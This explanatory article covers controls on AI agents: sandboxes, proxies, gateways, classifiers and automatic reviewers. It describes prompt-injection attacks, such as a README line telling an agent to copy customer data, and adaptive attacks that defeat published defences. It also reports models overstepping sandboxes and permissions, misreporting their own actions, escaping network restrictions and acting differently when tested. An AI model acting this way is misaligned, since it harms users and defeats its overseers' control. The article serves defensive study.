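# Mediation layers between AI agents and production systems: operating-system boundaries, isolated execution and proxies

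## From a model's output to a real effect

An AI *agent* is a language model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, the *harness*, sends the model its context, reads the output and carries out the actions specified in it. Companies now connect agents to source code, customer records and live servers, so a wrong or malicious line of text can lead to a deleted database table or a leaked password.

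A *mediation layer* is any component outside the model that can allow, change or refuse an action before it takes effect. Some are parts of the operating system, some are simulated computers in which the agent's commands run, and some are network services through which its requests travel. Engineers have used most of these techniques on ordinary programs for decades. They disagree about which one to rely on most when the program is an agent, and much of the disagreement is about what each component can check. The task below is invented, but its steps are typical.

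### Deleting old records, step by step

A developer types a request to clean up the old records in the staging database. Staging is a company's rehearsal copy of production, the live system that customers use. The harness puts the request into the model's input, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the list for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a shell tool that runs commands on the developer's own machine, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has added.

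The model's output contains a sentence or two about which records count as old, and then a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments:

```
{
  "id": "call_017",
  "name": "shell",
  "input": {
    "command": "psql service=staging -c \"DELETE FROM events WHERE created_at < '2025-10-01'\""
  }
}
```

The three fields, as described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, are an identifier for matching the result to the request later, the tool's name, and the arguments. Nothing has happened to any database yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own; the developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, must run the tool.

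The harness parses the block, finds the shell tool and starts a process, in this case `psql`, the standard command-line client for PostgreSQL databases. The harness then has no part in what happens until `psql` finishes.

To open a file or a connection, `psql` must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which alone controls files, memory, devices and the network. Each such request is a *system call*. One system call opens a settings file in the developer's home directory, and `psql` looks up "staging" in that file to find a network address, a user name and a password. Other system calls open a connection to that address and send bytes that `psql` has already encrypted.

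The database server decrypts the bytes, verifies the password, confirms that this user may delete from the table `events`, and finds 41,200 matching rows. It deletes them and commits the transaction, which makes the deletion permanent. After that, only a backup can restore the rows. The client prints the number of deleted rows, the harness appends that line to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that message.

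The same deletion could also go through *MCP*, the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools and data sources, if the developer used it to connect the database. The model would then call a function such as `delete_records`, with the table and the cut-off date in separate fields, and a separate program would send the request to the database. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails, so a check on shell commands would not apply to a deletion made through MCP.

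### What a check can read at each point

A check could be placed at six points on this path. The first is the model, which knows the most about the purpose of an action because it has the developer's request, the files it has read so far and its own reasoning. Training and instructions can make it pause over an ambiguous word like "old", but they don't guarantee that it will. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that defences in the model shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

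The harness has the whole tool call and the conversation that led to it. It can check the command against written rules, have a second model judge it, or show it to the developer and wait for approval. It has the text of the command but not the contents of the files the command refers to. For example, `service=staging` names an entry in a settings file, which the harness would not normally open. If the model had written the deletion into a script and then requested to run `cleanup.sh`, the command would contain only a file name.

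At a lower level, the kernel can enforce a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can read, write or contact while it runs. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, describes the input to such a check as requests from processes to perform operations on files, sockets (endpoints of network connections) and other objects. In the staging task, the kernel can check the true path of the settings file and the true address of the server, whatever the command called them, but it has no information about the developer's purpose.

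The fourth place is the edge of a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. If `psql` runs inside either one, its system calls go to the inner kernel, and the outer machine handles only network packets, disk blocks and any folders the owner has shared. Controls outside the inner kernel therefore have even less information about what the agent is doing, but they keep working after an agent has taken full control of everything inside.

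An *egress proxy* is a program that all outgoing network traffic must pass through and that can inspect or refuse it. It usually works from an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, commands or tools, with everything else refused. With *credential injection*, the proxy or a similar component adds the real key to a request outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds the key. A *gateway* stands between the agent and its tools and authenticates, checks, forwards and logs each tool call. Many gateways consult a *policy engine*, a program that applies written rules to a proposed action and returns allow or deny. For example, a rule for `delete_records` might deny any call with an empty date field.

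The database comes last. It receives the exact instruction and can count the rows, but it has no record of what the developer asked for. If the agent logs in with the developer's account, the database cannot distinguish the agent's instructions from the developer's.

The information needed to catch an error is spread unevenly along the path from output to effect. The model might omit the date condition, so that the command deletes every row in the table. Or the command might be correct, but someone has edited the settings file so that "staging" now points to the production server.

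| Where the check stands | The date condition is missing | "Staging" leads to production |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Readable next to the request, though the judge is the model that made the slip | Hidden, unless the model has read the settings file |
| Harness | Readable in the command, unless the command runs a script | Hidden behind the word "staging" |
| Operating system | Passes as uninterpreted text, then as encrypted bytes | Readable as a network address |
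| Virtual machine | Passes as encrypted bytes | Readable as a network address |
| Proxy and credential | Readable if the proxy decrypts the traffic and parses the database's language | Readable; the proxy can also withhold the production password |
| Database | Readable in full | A valid login and a valid command, unless the account has no right to delete |

A missing condition in a command is easy to see in the model's output and in the final effect, but nearly invisible in between. A command sent to the wrong server is easiest to catch at that middle stage, even though its content is no longer visible there.

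### Conditions for a check that holds

Being able to read an action is of little use if a program can bypass the component that reads it. Computer scientists worked out the conditions for a dependable check in the 1970s, when they were concerned about hostile users of shared mainframes. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a *reference monitor*, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

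His example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The *trusted computing base* is all the code that must be correct for a boundary to hold. A harness that decides, command by command, whether to use a sandbox is part of that sandbox's trusted computing base, however strong the kernel beneath it.

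*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned this kind of experience into design principles. One of them, *complete mediation*, is close to Anderson's second requirement. It requires that every access be checked, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. Suppose the developer approves `psql service=staging` in the morning and the harness stores the answer. At noon a colleague edits the settings file so that `staging` points to production. The harness reuses the morning's approval, and the afternoon's deletions reach production.

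*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent may also print a flight's passenger list. The equivalent for the staging task is a database account whose only permission is to delete from `events` on the staging server. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to be refused by default, which is the reasoning behind an allowlist. Somebody soon complains if an allowlist omits a legitimate action, but in normal use nobody may notice what a list of prohibitions has failed to block.

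A program can follow every access rule and still do what an attacker wants. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would write debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the records. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked in this way into misusing its own authority. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to keep them separate. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write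 to it, so that the compiler would write to the user's file using only the user's authority.

### Who or what causes the harm

An agent is a deputy that may take instructions from any text it reads. Before writing its command, the agent in the staging task might read the project's README file to learn how the tables relate, and an outsider might have added a line telling any AI assistant to copy the `customers` table to some address. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler because an ordinary program can keep the user's file name separate from its own permissions, but a model receives instructions and data as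 one sequence of tokens, with no internal boundary between them. David C concludes that developers should expect some attacks to succeed and use safeguards that contain no language model to limit what the system can do.

Hardy's remedy still has some value. The model is just as easy to confuse when its connection reaches only the staging database, but it can't follow a planted instruction to copy customer data it has no access to. *Information-flow control* instead labels data by source or secrecy and limits what the labelled data may influence or reach. The README's text would be labelled as coming from outside, and a rule could stop it from influencing any command that touches customer data.

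Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. A developer might paste in a destructive command without understanding it, or want records deleted before an audit. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. The agent might read "old" as "all", or respond to a failed login by searching the disk and trying a production password it finds there. Anthropic reports that better models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected ways round a restriction. External attackers use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness, the proxy and other parts of the system.

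How well a check near the model works depends a good deal on the source of the harmful action. If the user types the harmful request, the action matches the user's intent, and the model or a classifier has little reason to find it suspicious. A limit on access works the same way in all three cases. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is the developer, the model or the README. Anthropic therefore separates the likelihood of a failure from the *blast radius*, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. It says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the blast radius grows with every new permission. In its example, an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far wider use than one that writes to production.

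### How far an agent runtime resembles an operating system

A tool call is much like a system call, in which an untrusted program requests an action and a trusted one decides whether to perform it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a computer's processor, the agent runtime (the harness and the services around it) to the operating system, and MCP to the standard connections for peripherals. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) compares the mediation of tools to the system call. An article from O'Reilly bases its design on the split between user space, where ordinary programs run without privileges, and kernel space. The agent can only propose an action. A runtime that contains no model holds the keys, checks the proposal against fixed limits, and either executes or rejects it. In the article's example, a trading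 agent misreads a number and proposes an order for 15,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $40 million, and the runtime rejects the order because it exceeds a $50,000 limit.

The comparison with operating systems gives engineers a vocabulary and a stock of proven designs, but Lin and colleagues warn that an analogy "is not a theory". Steinder and Franke argue that it fails partly because a system call has a fixed form and documented effects, whereas a tool's meaning depends on natural language. An agent may read "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and make a well-formed call to `delete_records` with a wildcard, which matches everything. Operating systems also don't distinguish between operations that can be reversed, those that can be compensated for afterwards and those that are final. Steinder and Franke want platforms to add that distinction and require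 higher authorisation for final operations.

Hardware forces an ordinary program to go through the kernel for every file and connection, but once `psql` is running in the staging task, nothing comparable forces it to go back through the harness. The harness is therefore comparable to a kernel only where a real kernel, a virtual machine or a network control blocks the paths around it. Anthropic argues that although agents may be new, they still read files, open sockets and start processes, so mature tools can contain them. That is a good argument for using the lower layers to contain agents, but containment doesn't show whether the developer wanted those 41,200 rows deleted.

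### Five views on where the main control belongs

There are five views on where to control an agent's actions. Some people keep the main control in and around the model, through training, classifiers and human approval, because an action's purpose is visible only there. Others rely on the operating system to confine the agent's commands, since every file access and network connection has to go through the kernel anyway. A third group considers a kernel shared with the agent too large and too exposed to trust, and gives the agent a separate kernel or a whole machine. A fourth group wants gateways and proxies to check each action as it leaves for another system, where its arguments are still readable and the credentials can be kept from the agent. A fifth group wants the rules to follow the data, so that what an agent may do depends on where the information behind the action came from and how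 secret it is.

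## Why attention moved from testing models to designing runtimes

Much of the early work on prompt injection tried to make the model itself harder to fool. Confidence in that approach fell in late 2025, when researchers attacked a set of defences that had looked nearly perfect in their original tests and broke most of them. By then agents also had shells, credentials and connections to company systems, so a single failure could do far more damage.

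### Training and scoring the model, 2022 to 2024

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). It reaches the model through something the model retrieves, such as a web page. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

OpenAI's researchers responded by teaching models to rank their instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges. In its scheme, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank any text a tool returns. To produce training examples, the researchers rewarded a second model when the instructions it planted in web search results confused the target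 model. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the planted text were not there.

On the paper's measure, the trained model was 63% better at keeping its developer's instructions secret. Its resistance to jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety training) rose by more than 30%, although its training data contained no examples of them. It also refused some harmless requests. The model's ranking of instructions is only a learned tendency, unlike a processor's privilege levels, which the hardware enforces.

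Researchers also needed to measure how often an agent was fooled. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals make up 240 of the benchmark's 629 security cases. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to invite Dora, whose email address is on her website, while the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. Ordinary code then checks the simulated workspace to see whether the link was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

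Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents of 2024, and adding a separate attack detector cut that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. The researchers cautioned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They wanted others to add new attacks aimed at each new defence, but many later papers still reported results on a fixed set of attacks.

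### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. The AgentDojo team had asked for this kind of testing. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

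In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries some candidate texts, scores how close each one came to making the system misbehave, uses the best to write the next batch, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with reinforcement learning, with gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input would change the output), and with a search in which a language model rewrote promising candidates. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

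One of the 12, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences, but attacks found by the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the system required before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating that request didn't help. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.

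Separate detectors did little better. The search got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many ordinary documents. MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise instead of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, an instruction in the data probably caused it. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. An attacker who did know could add a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising, which raised the figure to 95%.

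These are close to worst-case figures. The attackers had large computing budgets, and when attacking detectors they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. An attacker who plants a line in a project's README gets much less feedback, and David C points out that failed tool calls may expose an attacker who is still refining the attack. Nasr and colleagues also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

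Even so, a low score on a fixed set of attacks is now very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. A more demanding automated test helps only partly. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the best available result is a serious but failed attempt to break it.

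### Small failure rates and many attempts

Suppose a much better defence lets through only one attack in a thousand. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It passes one half at the 693rd attempt. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the risk over 1,000 attempts to about 10%, but the risk is back at 63% after 10,000. An attacker who can email an agent automatically may be able to make 10,000 attempts with little effort.

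Real attempts are not independent, which can lower or raise the risk. If one email fails, a thousand copies of it may fail too. But an average success rate of 0.1% could also include one phrasing that works almost every time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for that phrasing and, after finding it, can use it against everyone who runs the same model.

The same calculation applies to an agent's own mistakes. An agent that makes 200 tool calls per task reaches 1,000 calls after five tasks. If each call has a 0.1% chance of a destructive mistake, the chance of at least one is no longer small. Repeated attempts don't add up in this way when a password is kept out of the agent's reach, because the thousandth attempt to use it fails for the same reason as the first. The boundary that protects the password is ordinary software and may have flaws, but engineers can usually fix them once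 they know about them.

### Agents with real access

AgentDojo's bank is simulated, so an agent's mistakes there lose no real money. When a developer asks a chat model for a command to delete old database rows and the model misinterprets "old", the developer may notice the error before running the command. The same model with a shell and a database login can run the command itself and delete the wrong rows before anyone has read it.

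Peter Vincent, chief technology officer of the agent-security platform Outerlimit, dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model and updates to its interface for building assistants. He writes that models could use tools before then, but clumsily and unreliably. Coding agents have since taken tool use furthest. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, notes in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers leave automatic approval on, so the agent works with all of the developer's permissions and very little supervision. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, coding agents also use MCP to query databases and change live infrastructure.

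In December 2025 David C told developers to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools. The owner therefore determines how much damage an attack can do when deciding what the agent can reach. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident brought the argument about access to people who had never followed the research on prompt injection.

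### What agencies and practitioners now advise

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them "broad or unrestricted access". They also recommend that a central policy service check identity and permission on every request, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

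In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An account with no right to delete logs would have protected them. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not have helped, because the insider made the request directly rather than through hidden text.

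The agencies also advise against relying on evaluations alone, because results can change with small changes in wording, test conditions only partly resemble real use, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. The same document still recommends measures aimed at the model, including adversarial training, filters for prompt injection, red-teaming (deliberate attacks by a friendly team) and a clear ranking of instructions in the prompt.

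In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote blunter guidance with three AWS specialists for companies that already have agents running or in development. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Their example is an agent instructed to show each user only the records that user may see. They warn that somebody will eventually persuade the agent to ignore that instruction. They would run the database query with the user's own permissions and filter the results before the model receives them, so the agent has no other records to reveal.

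For Rittenhouse and Johnson, the most important measure is a policy engine that refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it. They also advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent, because injected instructions could then make the agent send the data out. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. That confidence score probably comes from a model, in which case a model is part of the control and the slogan overstates the guidance.

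### What model tests still decide

Many of the people announcing this shift sell related products. AWS recommends a gateway that refuses tool calls by default, and its AgentCore product provides one. Cloudflare, which sells network security, argues in *The Agent Access Model* that "the prompt is not a perimeter" and that enforcement belongs in the harness and the network. Vincent's company is in the same market. Companies like these also contribute to official thinking. When a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, asked industry in January 2026 how to secure agents, AWS sent a response, described in its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*.

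A vendor's claim that the whole field has moved on is weak evidence that it has, but that doesn't make vendors wrong about the limits of model-level defences. The strongest evidence against those defences came from a group that included employees of three leading model developers, who had no obvious commercial reason to want that result. David C, writing for a government agency with no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion and warned readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

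OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that attention hasn't moved away from testing models entirely. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but held it back after internal tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

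A better runtime would have dealt with only some of these faults. A sandbox can block access to an outside service that the agent has no permission to use. But if the agent is allowed to delete from the staging database, does so, and then reports that it deleted nothing, the sandbox won't stop it, although a log kept outside the agent would expose the false report. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* similarly points out that Nvidia's new containment products leave OpenAI to fix how its models behave inside the boundary. A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies also can't assume that all of them will contain it well.

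OpenAI's containment also failed that month. On 20 September a different model, which was supposed to be offline during training, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The advice has changed mainly about where to look for a guarantee. Agencies and practitioners now expect the runtime to limit the damage from failures, and they treat the model's training as a way to make failures rarer. Work on the model continues. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) still uses AgentDojo, testing 13 models to find out whether a comparison of their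 security holds when the attack takes a different route.

Testing has also expanded to include the runtime. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of another vendor, Pillar Security, argued in a September 2026 column for SC Media that companies should "test the system, not just the model". He proposes blocking an agent's task, breaking one of its tools or feeding it hostile text, then checking that the surrounding controls stop what it tries next and that staff can revoke its credentials and shut it down.

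It is much less clear how many companies do any of this. Help Net Security cites McKinsey figures showing that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance. OWASP describes developers who leave automatic approval on while the agent runs with the developer's full permissions. These developers still depend almost entirely on the model.

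## The case for relying on the model, classifiers and human approval

Whether a deletion is a mistake depends on what somebody wanted. `DELETE FROM events`, with no date condition, is disastrous if the developer asked to remove old records, but routine if she asked for an empty table before a test. A rule based only on the command has to allow both or refuse both. People who keep the main control in and around the model argue that a person or a language model must compare the action with the request, because nothing else can.

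Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such cases, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. In two of them, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, issued a command that was not unusual in itself. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

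People also tend to loosen fixed rules, because precise ones interrupt legitimate work, and the looser rules no longer protect them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

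### Training against injection

OpenAI now automates the attacks it trains against, using GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red's training as self-play, in which attacker and target improve against each other. The attacker earns a reward when its planted instructions succeed, as in Wallace and colleagues' earlier work.

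In OpenAI's own tests, these indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure equivalent to 0.21% for Astra, released in September. But OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and testing, so outside benchmarks are better evidence.

The best-known figures on attack success come from Gray Swan, a security firm. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. TechFeed reports that a newer benchmark has since replaced that one because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The May figures therefore can't be compared with later ones.

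On the newer benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. For Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, the success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, although Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instruction.

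OpenAI reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used a different set of 1,810, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's attacks also came from contests held before Astra's release, and nobody had tuned them to Astra. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had equally good scores by adapting their attacks to each one.

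The rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Five months later, no attempts succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is substantial progress, though OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

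Training can reduce overreach as well. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, against 3.4% for the newer Astra. Giving the models a written policy on when to stop and ask cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

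Anthropic found a similar improvement in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, apart from its sibling Fable 5.2, so its good behaviour there is a weaker guide to real use. Some overreach remains. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says the known cases had minimal effects.

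### Classifiers and approval prompts

A classifier is a model used for one narrow decision. On the input side, Claude Code's probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning, and the agent receives both the passage and the warning. In the staging task, the agent would still read the planted line in the README, along with a reminder to stick to what the user asked for.

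An output classifier instead examines the proposed action and can stop it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards of this general kind cut the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. They helped much less for Opus 4.6 at its graphical interface, where the 200-attempt success rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

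With an approval prompt, the harness shows the user the command and runs it only if they agree. The user can usually turn off the prompt for similar commands. Claude Code worked this way at launch, reading files freely but asking before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew, which it calls approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently read some requests.

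A controlled trial gives firmer evidence of fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode. But the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain all of it.

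### A second model as the reviewer

In automatic review, another model decides whether to approve an agent's action, instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way, but their makers' accounts and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation show that they differ in which actions go to the reviewer and what the reviewer reads.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
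|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before shell commands, web requests, external tool calls and edits outside the project, unless a narrow user rule already allows them | When the agent asks to do something its sandbox or approval rules don't already allow |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request |
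| What a refusal does | Returns the reason and tells the agent to find a safer path | Returns the reason and tells the agent to find a materially safer path or ask the user |
| When it stops trying | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over | After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the reviewer because it could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It withholds tool results because they can contain hostile text. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the resulting request. However, without tool results, the reviewer can't check where a job number or a file name came from. OpenAI gives its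 reviewer more context, which exposes it to more text that an attacker may have written.

Auto mode decides in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block if in doubt. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. But the second pass also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught, and the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

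Anthropic claims that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions and misses the other 17%. The estimate rests on only 52 real cases, nine of which got through, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks, but the cases were synthetic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The test included attacks Anthropic had never been given, which makes the improvement more believable.

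In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history. This is a problem for the earlier argument about the purpose of an action. A model can compare a command with a request, but ordinary requests are vague, and the comparison is least reliable in the cases where a fixed rule cannot help.

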